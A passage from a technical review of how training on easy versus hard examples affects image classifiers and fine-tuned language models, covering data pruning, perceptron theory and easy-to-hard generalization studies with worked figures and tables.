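If models that weren't used to sort the data fail on the same correctly labelled examples, selection can't have caused those failures. They are real weaknesses in the models, whether or not the examples lie near a boundary.

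Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this effect in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google. They wrote questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept a question only if at least one of five language models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that produced a failure among seven models, again with four attempts each.

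The accuracy ceiling from the digit study also applies here, but it is calculated over attempts. Each original question had at least one failure in 20 attempts and each variant at least one in 28, so the panels' average accuracy could be at most 95% on the original questions and 96.4% on the variants. Kelly and colleagues later tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after question collection ended. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, close to the panels' maximum. A question that one model failed in spring 2026 was therefore usually not hard for the best models a few months later.

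Some questions remained hard for many models. In one group of four closely related questions on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. That question had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three had 11 failures combined. In groups where at least three models failed, the most-failed question had 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the group.

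These shared failures are informative because Kelly and colleagues had checked the questions. They first kept only the 251 groups whose original question at least three of four people solved. A closer review then removed 115 of these, or 46%, for ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Without this review, many of the models' apparent failures would have come from faulty questions. However, sorting and testing weren't fully separate, because some tested models' answers influenced the review and the choice of which variant to drop from each group. The benchmark also has no equivalent of easy-only training, so it can show that failures are real but not that a gap in training caused them.

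### A controlled version of the digit experiment

The following design for MNIST would separate the effect of easy-only training from the effects of selection, set size and wrong labels.

1. Score all 70,000 images with several runs each of several designs, using Smith and colleagues' ten-part division so that no network scores an image it trained on.
2. Have people check the labels of all images that any network missed, along with a random sample of the rest, and correct or remove the faulty ones.
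3. Set aside a random fifth of the images for testing. If 3.7% of images are hard, as in the original study, these 14,000 test images include about 515 hard ones.
4. From the other 56,000, take all the easy images, about 53,900. As the size-matched control, draw a random sample of the same size from the same 56,000. It will include about 2,000 hard images.
5. Train networks of designs that took no part in the sorting on each of the two sets, several times and for the same number of steps.
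6. Report accuracy separately for test images that no sorting network missed, that one missed, that two missed, and so on.

Even if both groups of networks were tested on the same images, chance errors in the sorting would put ordinary images in the hard set and make the difference between the groups look smaller. If half of the hard images are ordinary and easy-only training lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on the other half, accuracy on the whole hard set falls by only about 10 points. Scoring each level separately reduces this problem, since images that several networks missed are much less likely to be in the hard set by chance.

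The label check in the second step has to cover the training images too. Sorting removes most mislabelled images from the easy set, while a random sample contains them at about the same rate as the full dataset. Without the check, the easy-trained networks would learn from cleaner labels, which could hide some of the harm of training without hard images.

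## Image classifiers trained on easy or hard examples

Researchers have often compared networks trained on easy images with networks trained on the same number of hard images, to find out which images they can discard to shorten training. Sometimes the networks trained on easy images do better, even on a test set that contains both kinds. The outcome depends mainly on how much training data there is, how difficult the task is and how many labels are wrong.

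### Slices of 5,000 images

Carlini and colleagues ranked the training images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adversarial distance, from atypical images (small distance) to typical ones (large distance). They then trained networks on 5,000 consecutively ranked images, roughly a tenth of each training set, and measured accuracy on the test set.

On MNIST, training on the 5,000 most atypical images gave the best accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, the best training slice started at the 60th percentile, slightly more typical than the average image, and gave 77%. Fashion-MNIST also did best with a slice from the middle. Carlini and colleagues suggest that nearly all of MNIST is so easy that a network gains most from the exceptions, while the other two datasets are too difficult to learn from exceptions alone. Wrong and misleading labels also affect accuracy. About 10% of the 5,000 most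 atypical images were memorised exceptions, and putting wrong labels on 10% of any slice lowered accuracy by about 10%.

A second experiment varied the number of training images, using either the most typical or the most atypical ones. On MNIST, training on the atypical images worked better at every training set size. On Fashion-MNIST, the typical images worked better up to roughly 10,000 images, and the atypical ones worked better beyond that. On CIFAR-10, the change came at roughly 20,000 images.

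Networks trained only on typical images remained extremely accurate on typical test images but lost almost all accuracy on atypical ones. An easy-to-hard test is meant to detect this pattern, and here a smaller training set can't explain it. However, the best training images for a given test image weren't always the ones most like it. Carlini and colleagues tested each slice's network on test images of every rank. Networks trained on atypical slices did best at every rank on MNIST, and those trained on middle slices did best on the other two collections.

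### A teacher and a student

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, explain why the better choice between easy and hard examples depends on the amount of data. They study data pruning, which means discarding part of a training set before training. Their theory uses perceptrons, linear classifiers that output the sign of a weighted sum. A student perceptron learns from labels supplied by a teacher perceptron.

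1. Each input x is a list of N random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has a list of weights T and gives x the label y = sign(T·x), which is +1 or −1.
2. A first student, the probe, trains briefly on P examples and ends up with weights J. The margin of an example is m = J·(yx). A large margin marks an easy example and a small one a hard example.
3. The researcher keeps a fraction f of the examples, either the easiest or the hardest.
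4. A new student trains on those examples from scratch.

The new student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180°. At 90°, the error is 50%, the same as guessing.

Suppose N is 200, the teacher's weights have length 1 and the probe matches the teacher exactly. The margin is then the distance to the teacher's boundary. Each input has a part along the teacher's weights, whose size is the margin, and a part at right angles to them, whose length is about 14. Only the first part carries information about the teacher. Its size averages 2.06 in the easiest tenth of examples and 0.06 in the hardest tenth.

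A very simple student just adds up the vectors yx. The parts along the teacher's weights all point the same way and accumulate, while the other parts largely cancel out. With n examples and an average margin of m̄, the student's angle θ to the teacher is given approximately by

tan θ = 1 / (m̄ √(n/N))

| 200 examples chosen from | Average margin | Angle to the teacher | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
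| The easiest tenth | 2.06 | 26° | 14% |
| All examples | 0.80 | 51° | 29% |
| The hardest tenth | 0.06 | 86° | 48% |

With few examples, the easy ones point the student in roughly the right direction, and the hard ones tell it almost nothing.

Suppose a student is within 5.7° of the teacher, which gives a test error of 3.2%. It classifies virtually all of the easiest tenth of examples correctly, so more examples of that kind can't indicate which way to rotate it toward the teacher. It misclassifies 28% of the hardest tenth, which account for nearly nine tenths of its errors.

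The simple student can't use this information because its training never checks its answers. Sorscher and colleagues' students are instead trained to find the boundary that classifies every training example correctly with the largest possible margin. If there are fewer examples than weights, such a boundary generally exists whatever the labels are, so a student can fit hard examples using parts of them that are unrelated to the teacher. Once the examples greatly outnumber the weights, few boundaries fit them all, and if the examples lie close to the teacher's boundary, any boundary that fits them must also run close to it.

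The best margin therefore shrinks as the training set grows. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that intermediate margins are best for training sets of intermediate size, which fits the results for the middle slices in Carlini and colleagues' first experiment.

Choosing hard examples can reduce the student's error much faster than choosing examples at random. With random examples, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to their number, so halving it takes twice as many. If the researcher instead keeps only the hardest examples from a pool, and keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number kept.

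This works only if the probe is accurate, because examples near an inaccurate probe's boundary may be far from the teacher's. If the probe is off by 10°, which gives it an error rate of 5.6%, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20°, that threshold rises to 46%.

The theory also treats the probe as if it had learned from other data without using any of the available labels. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) drops this assumption. Its first classifier learns from a random part of the pool and then chooses further examples near its own boundary, with the total number of labels fixed. Using too few labels to train the first classifier led to poor choices, and using too many left few for the chosen examples. The same trade-off appeared in an experiment on diagnosing pneumonia from chest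 X-rays.

### From perceptrons to photographs

Sorscher and colleagues found the same change on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Training on hard images worked better when the starting pool was large, and training on easy images worked better when it was small. They measured each image's difficulty with EL2N, the distance between a network's predicted class probabilities early in training and the correct answer, averaged over ten networks.

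They compared several ways of choosing the hardest images in ImageNet. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five most probable. A network trained on all the images reached 90.8%.

| Images kept | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.8% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| Hardest by memorisation | 90.2% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
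| Hardest by EL2N (20 networks) | 90.3% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 88.7% |
| Hardest by error count (10 networks) | 89.4% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 88.5% |

Memorisation measures how much a network's chance of classifying an image correctly rises when the image is in its training set. The last row scores each image by how many networks misclassify it. This score comes from Meding and colleagues' work and is the closest to the one in the digit study. Training on images chosen this way gave worse results than training on random ones in three of the four columns. The differences are under one percentage point, and some rows come from a single network per setting, so chance could explain them. Still, networks don't necessarily learn much from the images they tend to misclassify.

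Selecting examples by any of the scores also made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues partly rebalanced them. Carlini and colleagues don't mention doing this. The most typical Fashion-MNIST examples by their retraining score, which closely tracks adversarial distance, include almost no shirts. A network trained on those examples would do badly on shirts simply because it had seen so few. An easy-to-hard test has the same problem, since removing hard digits removes more nines than other digits.

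Pre-training can reduce the number of images a classifier needs. Sorscher and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on a much larger version of ImageNet and trained it further on parts of CIFAR-10. Training on a well-chosen tenth of the images, or 5,000, matched or exceeded the accuracy from training on all of them. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, a network without pre-training did poorly when trained on the 5,000 most atypical images. The two studies used different difficulty scores, but a network that already recognises the obvious cases can probably learn well from a harder training set.

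An example's difficulty can also change during training. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) tracked generated images that a network misclassified when they were added to its training set, and found that the error on these images had been lower earlier in training. A difficulty ranking made once, before training, can't reflect such changes.

### Ten images per class or a hundred

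In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on much smaller parts of ImageNet, using 10, 50 or 100 of the roughly 1,200 training images in each class. Besides EL2N, they used a forgetting score, which counts how often a network misclassifies an image it previously classified correctly. In the table, "Best EL2N" means images whose difficulty suits the size of the training set. In the last column, the network learned from another network's class probabilities instead of the ordinary labels.

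| Training images | 10 per class | 50 per class | 100 per class | 100 per class, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.1% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 62.9% |
| Least forgotten (easy) | 4.1% | 17.7% | 26.7% | 63.2% |
| Most forgotten (hard) | 3.2% | 22.9% | 37.2% | 62.4% |
| Highest EL2N (hard) | 1.7% | 7.0% | 12.8% | 62.1% |
| Best EL2N | 10.3% | 38.1% | 47.2% | 63.3% |

When images are ranked by forgetting score, the results show the change that Sorscher and colleagues predicted. Easy images were slightly better than hard ones at 10 per class, and hard ones were clearly better at 50 and 100. But a random sample of the same size beat both in every case. The choice of score also matters. At 100 images per class, the hard images chosen by one score gave nearly three times the accuracy of those chosen by the other.

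The best EL2N difficulty rose with the number of images. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) uses a similar rule to select images. When it discards 80% of the images, it chooses from easy images on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, but from images of medium difficulty on ImageNet, which has more images per class.

The last column shows a limit to all these findings. When the student was trained on class probabilities from a trained network, the choice of images made a difference of only 1.2 percentage points. Dey and colleagues gave the student a new set of probabilities for every altered version of an image, such as a crop. A label identifies a picture only as a husky, whereas the probabilities might also indicate that it looks rather like a wolf, so even an easy image carries some information about where the boundary lies.

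Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, also found that random samples are hard to beat when little data remains. They removed images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 step by step, starting with the easiest, until almost none were left. They could discard about 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 with hardly any loss, but removing images at random worked nearly as well. In the most extreme cases, keeping the easiest images was better than keeping the hardest, and a random sample was better than either.

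Freese and Theunissen's result for MNIST disagrees with that of Carlini and colleagues, who found that training on atypical images worked better than training on typical ones at every training set size. Freese and Theunissen used different difficulty scores and a network without convolutional layers, and they removed nearly all of the training data in their most heavily pruned sets. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

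### When the labels are wrong

In the perceptron theory, every label is correct. Freese and Theunissen also repeated their experiments after randomly changing the labels of 30% of the training images. Most of the mislabelled images moved to the hard end of the ranking. Keeping the hardest images made accuracy collapse, because wrong labels made up a growing share of the remaining training set. Accuracy improved when they discarded the hardest images first. With EL2N, this worked about as well as using a list of the wrong labels to discard the mislabelled images first.

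Label errors can also come from an imperfect classifier, which makes most of its errors near the boundary. In the perceptron example above, a labeller 5.7° from the teacher would mislabel 28% of the hardest tenth and almost none of the easiest tenth. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) proves that for labels from such a classifier, with plentiful data and an accurate way of judging difficulty, keeping the hardest examples is best if the labels are nearly perfect, and keeping the easiest is best if the labeller is poor.

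Simulations also compared hard examples with random ones. Discarding data helped only when data was plentiful and the labels were good. In the other three combinations of data quantity and label quality, keeping all the data gave the lowest error.

On ImageNet, Dohmatob and colleagues used one network to label images and judge their difficulty. Keeping the easy images worked better when this network had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. This fits the theory, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the amount of data and the quality of the labels changed together.

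### Training on what a first model got right

An informal experiment on text seems to show that a model can improve by learning only from easy examples. The experimenter trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, on 20,000 pieces of text labelled positive or negative. The model then classified another 480,000, and the experimenter trained a second model only on those the first got right. The first model was 91.5% accurate on separate validation texts, and the second was 93.4% accurate.

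If the first model classified 91.5% of the 480,000 texts correctly, the second was trained on about 439,000 texts, 22 times as many as the first. The experiment doesn't show whether leaving out the misclassified texts helped or hurt, because it includes no model trained on all 480,000 texts or on a random sample of 439,000.

The filter probably also removed most of the wrong labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and the first model predicts the true class of 95% of the texts, whether or not their labels are correct. Its predictions then match 91.4% of the labels, close to the reported accuracy. A wrong label passes the filter only if the model makes the same mistake, so wrong labels make up 0.2% of the remaining texts. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse this kind of filter, which keeps an example only if a second labeller agrees with its label.

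The filter also let through many texts that weren't especially easy, because it kept any text that the first model classified correctly, even barely. When the experimenter kept only the texts that the first model had classified correctly with high confidence, the second model did much worse. This agrees with the image results, since with so many examples, the ones near the boundary should be the most valuable.

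In a version with CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, the first network trained for only two epochs and reached 65.6%. The second trained for the full duration on the images that the first had classified correctly, and reached 70.8%. The second network had fewer images than the first, so the gain needs a different explanation, which may be the longer training.

The first network's correct answers also did not measure difficulty well. If it recognised 31% of the images and guessed on the rest, half of its guesses would have been right, and more than half of the images that passed the filter would have been lucky guesses. Here too, the gain disappeared when only images classified correctly with high confidence remained.

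### Consequences for the easy-to-hard test

An easy-to-hard score from one training set size may not hold at another. On CIFAR-10, easy images could train a better network than hard ones with 5,000 training images but a worse one with 30,000. Repeating the test at several sizes, each with its own random control, would show whether leaving out hard images does more harm as the amount of data grows.

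In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, atypical images were the most useful on the collection that the digit study used, so the harm the study reports might be smaller on a more difficult collection with equally few images. The study also changed the mix of difficulty much less than they did, because it removed less than a tenth of its images, while each of their slices left out about nine tenths.

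Pruning studies usually measure accuracy on the whole test set, where a large drop in accuracy on a few hard images barely changes the overall figure. Good results in these studies therefore don't show that a network trained on easy images will do well on hard ones.

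## Language models trained on easy or hard questions

Studies of language models have looked more directly at how a model trained on easy examples does on hard ones. Most use questions with a single right answer, often multiple-choice, so the model picks one of a few options, much as a classifier does. The models have already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the researchers only fine-tune them, which means training them further on a small set of questions. Studies from 2024 to 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about whether easy questions are enough for fine-tuning.

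### Dataset cartography

An earlier study came out against easy examples. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large and recorded, after every epoch, the probability p_e that it gave to the correct label of each training example. From these probabilities they calculated two numbers per example, over E epochs:

confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

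variability σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)² ]

If the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95 in each of four epochs, the confidence is 0.95 and the variability is 0. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.55 and the variability is 0.30.

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map with three regions. Most examples are easy-to-learn, with high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability "ambiguous", meaning that the model's predictions change, though people may have no doubt about the answer.

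They then trained new models, each on a third of the data. The table shows accuracy for WinoGrande, a collection of sentences that each have a gap and two candidate words to fill it. The last column shows accuracy on a separately written test of the same kind.

| Training questions | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest confidence (easy-to-learn) | 69.4% | 83.9% |
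| Hard-to-learn | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Highest variability ("ambiguous") | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the easiest third gave scores 3.9 percentage points lower on WinoGrande and 1.7 points lower on the separate test than training on the random third, a control of the same size. The WinoGrande comparison is close to an easy-to-hard test, because adversarial filtering had made the evaluation questions harder.

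Difficult examples weren't enough by themselves. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the 17% of examples with the highest variability, or fewer, it did no better than guessing, although random samples of the same size still worked. Training succeeded when they replaced a tenth of that 17% with easy-to-learn examples. Many hard-to-learn examples were also mislabelled. The researchers trained a simple classifier to flag suspicious examples by the model's low confidence in their labels, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged WinoGrande questions themselves. They judged 67% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others.

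### Supervision gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using much larger models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used four question sets: ARC (school science), the high-school and college science questions from MMLU, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require combining several facts) and GSM8K (school maths word problems).

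The study measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), the number of reasoning steps, the length of the question and the length of the answer. The seventh is based on how much probability four smaller language models give to the correct answer.

Their main training method was in-context learning, which puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They also trained linear classifiers on the model's internal vectors and fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added weights. Both used 160 questions. The easy and hard training sets were always the same size.

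To compare the two, Hase and colleagues calculate the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies after training on easy and on hard questions, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy with no examples. Suppose a model gets 50% right with no examples, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training. The ratio is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), so easy training recovers 80% of the gap.

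The ratio becomes unstable when hard training helps little, because the denominator is small. Accuracies of 50%, 51.6% and 52% also give 80%, but one more percentage point for easy training would raise the ratio to 130%, and one fewer would lower it to 30%. In the first example, the same change moves the ratio by only 10 percentage points. In one of the paper's supplementary comparisons, Llama 2 answered 60.9% of hard StrategyQA questions correctly with no examples, 61.0% with hard examples and 67.5% with easy ones, a ratio of about 6,600%.

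The table gives the main results for in-context learning, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Collection and measure | Easy | Hard | Gap recovered | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96% ± 10 | 1,588 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% ± 36 | 1,588 |
| ARC, kind of thinking | 1–2 | 4–5 | 100% ± 20 | 1,588 |
| MMLU, level of study | High school | College | 97% ± 59 | 603 |
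| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 | 427 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 | 333 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy training usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. The evidence for this is good when ARC questions are divided by school grade. For StrategyQA, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, so easy training could be useless or much better than hard training. When they compared the shortest and longest 30% of questions, measured by question or answer length, the published accuracies give recovery ratios between 43% and 72%.

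The model-based measure is the closest to how examples are sorted in an easy-to-hard test. The easy and hard sets were again the easiest 30% and hardest 30% of the questions. The recovery calculated from the accuracies was 79% to 84% on ARC (depending on how the smaller models were trained), 70% on StrategyQA and 116% on MMLU.

Part of the 17-point difference between training on easy and hard StrategyQA questions may have little to do with difficulty. With no examples, Llama 2 got only 26.9% of the hard questions right, far worse than guessing on yes/no questions. Training on easy questions raised this to 66.6%, and training on hard ones raised it to 83.6%. The hard questions were selected partly because the smaller models, also without examples, got them wrong, and Llama 2 evidently makes many of the same errors. If the smaller models tended to answer "no", for instance, most of the hard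 questions would have the answer "yes", and training on them could teach Llama 2 to answer "yes" more often.

The recovery ratio can also be high when easy training has a real disadvantage. On GSM8K, in-context learning scored 23.7% on hard problems when the examples were easy and 28.2% when they were hard. The recovery is still 79%, because the model solves hardly any problems without examples. On easy test problems the order was reversed, with 68.3% after easy training and 62.3% after hard training. Easy training was therefore 6.0 points better on easy problems and 4.5 points worse on hard ones, and the ratio doesn't reflect this 10.5-point change between the two test sets.

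### Training on one tenth at a time

In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues challenged the claim that training on easy questions is enough. They estimated each question's Rasch difficulty from the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 language models per dataset. The datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks that earlier models did badly on) and MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries). They divided each dataset into tenths by difficulty and fine-tuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one tenth at a time. They then compared each model's accuracy on the other tenths with its accuracy before fine-tuning.

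Accuracy rose most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest tenth of questions improved the largest model on nearby levels, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale onwards. When training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training, whether the training questions were the easier or the harder ones. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on ARC. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, but the Llama models mostly didn't.

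Wrong labels don't seem to explain the results. Kordi and colleagues looked through the hardest questions in each dataset and found no systematic mislabelling. In the hardest tenth of GSM8K they found five wrong labels, less than 4%. A random quarter of the language models also ranked the questions by difficulty almost exactly as all of them did.

The individual comparisons are less stable. MuSR has 756 questions, or about 75 per level, so at 50% accuracy the standard error for a level is 5.8 percentage points. A drop of a few points in one comparison could therefore be sampling error. The evidence for the overall pattern is that it recurs across datasets and models.

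The design doesn't measure the accuracy of a model trained and tested on the same level, because a model can't be tested on its own training questions. Without that accuracy, the supervision gap can't be calculated. The design also lacks a control model trained on the same number of questions from a random mixture of levels, so some of the weak transfer may come from fine-tuning on so few questions.

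The choice of starting models also matters, because all seven had already been tuned to follow instructions and answer questions. A few more examples could therefore improve them less and harm them more. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned them on the solutions supplied with the MATH dataset, every model became considerably worse. The researchers avoided this by replacing those solutions with correct ones written by a Qwen or a Llama model. Some of the losses on other datasets may also be side effects of fine-tuning.

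### Whose difficulty, and what kind of training

Other studies in the dispute differ in who defines difficulty and in how the models learn.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced six datasets with a numerical difficulty for every question. The difficulties come from the results of human contestants and players for competition mathematics, programming problems and chess puzzles, and from the results of thousands of language models for GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande. According to Kordi and colleagues, these models were selected so that their rankings matched human judgements. Ding and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning and found that models did best when the training and test questions were equally difficult, which agrees with the later result.

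In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH problems that people had sorted into five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and 4–5 as hard. They fine-tuned a 34-billion-parameter model on written solutions. It solved 35.4% of 500 test problems after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on only the easy ones. In three other comparisons, training on only easy problems lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points. These figures cover test problems of every level. If about 55% of the test problems are hard, as in the full collection, and the whole 3.2-point drop came from them, accuracy on hard problems fell by about 6 points.

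Sun and colleagues got better results from easy problems by using them to train a second model, called a reward model, to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. They used this model to choose among candidate solutions to hard problems, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce highly rated answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.0%, ahead of models that had learned from the answers at all five levels. It had access to the hard problems during training, though not to their answers, so only its supervision was limited to easy problems.

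Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), as summarised by Kordi and colleagues, also used reinforcement learning but measured each example's difficulty by how well a language model did on it. Training on the hardest examples gave the largest gains, and training on easy examples gave very little.

| Study | Whose difficulty | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mainly people's | Examples in the prompt, linear classifiers, fine-tuning | Easy training is nearly as good as hard training on hard questions |
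| Sun and colleagues | People's | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | A judge trained on easy problems helps on hard ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Both | Fine-tuning | Matching difficulty works best |
| Pikus and colleagues | Models' | Reinforcement learning | The hardest examples work best |
| Kordi and colleagues | Models' | Fine-tuning | Gains stay near the training level |

Neither column explains why the studies' results differ. Two of the studies use reinforcement learning and reach opposite conclusions, and Hase and colleagues found high recovery whether they measured difficulty for models or for people.

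### A small model and level 4 mathematics

The capability of the model being trained is another difference. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on MATH problems from either difficulty levels 1–3 or all five levels. After brief fine-tuning, they used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, here four, and GRPO increases the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

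Leaving hard problems out of training seemed to help models with 1.5 billion parameters solve hard problems. The model trained on easy problems scored 29.0% on level 4 and 14.9% on level 5, while the one trained on all levels scored 24.9% and 12.5%.

Yadav and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random 45% of the full training set, the same number of problems as in levels 1–3. This model did worse than the one trained on everything. So having less data can't explain the advantage of the easy set, at least at this model size.

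The advantage is uneven across subjects. The headline figures are unweighted averages over four subjects, and most of the gain on level 4 comes from geometry, where accuracy rose from 12.0% to 23.2%. Accuracy in number theory didn't change. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 661 level 4 problems, 125 of them in geometry. Counting every problem equally, the scores are 33.0% and 29.7%, a difference of 22 problems, 14 of them in geometry. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training on easy problems raised the level 4 average from 36.7% to 38.1%, but only because accuracy in algebra rose by 12 points. It fell slightly in the other three subjects. The paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

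A small model may learn little from very hard problems because it rarely solves them. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 81% of groups (0.95⁴), which leaves no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. If it solves a problem half the time, 87.5% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. Yadav and colleagues also gave small rewards for formatting, and GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so when all four answers are wrong, trivial differences in format can have a large influence on the update. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more, which can solve more of the hard problems, but they didn't test this.

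### Difficult for people or difficult for models

A question that is easy for a child can be hard for a language model. One third-grade question in ARC is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth by Kordi and colleagues' measure, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams is in the easiest tenth.

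Across the datasets, most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a similar mismatch in French quiz questions. On the topics where models were weakest, five French speakers did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to chance at every level.

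If difficulty for people were unrelated to difficulty for models, questions that are easy for people would be as mixed in difficulty for models as a random sample, so it would be no surprise that training on them works. This probably explains some of Hase and colleagues' results. GSM8K fits the explanation well, because the number of steps does track difficulty for models there, and matching the training problems to the test problems made a clear difference.

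It can't be the whole explanation, because the recovery was also at least 70% with the model-based measure. The results on MATH are also hard to compare because Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems, so even their easiest tenth would belong to Sun and colleagues' hard set.

### Eliciting knowledge or teaching it

Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from earlier training. If so, the difficulty of the examples shouldn't matter much. Their own check supports this more strongly than they acknowledge. When they prompted Llama 2 with trivial questions in the right format, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny, its accuracy on college science questions rose from 48.8% to 52.7%. High-school examples gave 54.0% and college examples 53.6%. By the formula above, the trivial questions recover 81% of the gap.

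Hase and colleagues argue that the model was learning more than the format, because accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples. That is a reasonable interpretation of the remaining differences, but most of the improvement on these questions required no science. They also note that the test questions may have been in the models' original training data, in which case the examples could be eliciting some memorised answers.

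In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) provide another case where a model gets better at something it can already partly do. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on sums that it had solved in eight out of eight attempts, and gave more weight to the solutions it had produced with the least uncertainty. Its accuracy on longer sums rose from 10.6% to 22.4%, although all the training sums were easier than the test sums. The share of test sums that it solved at least once in eight attempts rose less, from 51.5% to 59.3%, so much of the gain came from more reliably solving sums it could already sometimes solve. On GSM8K the gains were smaller, and one way of ranking the solutions made the model worse.

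Teaching a model a new procedure seems to require examples with a wider range of difficulty. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied systems of equations in which each variable depends on others, so a model has to solve them in the right order. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for correct final answers and tested it on problems of complexity 15.

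| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Complexity 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Complexity 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on problems of complexity 1 to 10 did far better than the one trained only on problems as hard as the test problems, even though its own training problems were all easier. For a simplified model and task, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that without simple examples, training makes practically no progress for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem. With simple examples, the model first succeeds on those, then extends the same step to longer chains. But training on very simple problems alone also failed. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. Training on only very easy or only very hard questions generally worked less well than training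 on a varied mixture.

The models' starting points account for more of the disagreement than the other differences do. Llama 2 had a lot to gain from being shown how to answer, which easy examples could do, but Kordi and colleagues' models had already been tuned to answer questions. The starting point doesn't explain everything, since the chat version of Llama 2 had also been tuned already and still gained at least three points on college questions from examples of every level. Those examples were in the prompt, so they couldn't damage the model's weights as fine-tuning can. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) also found that the method matters. Training on small planning problems helped with large ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used.

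### The width of the gap

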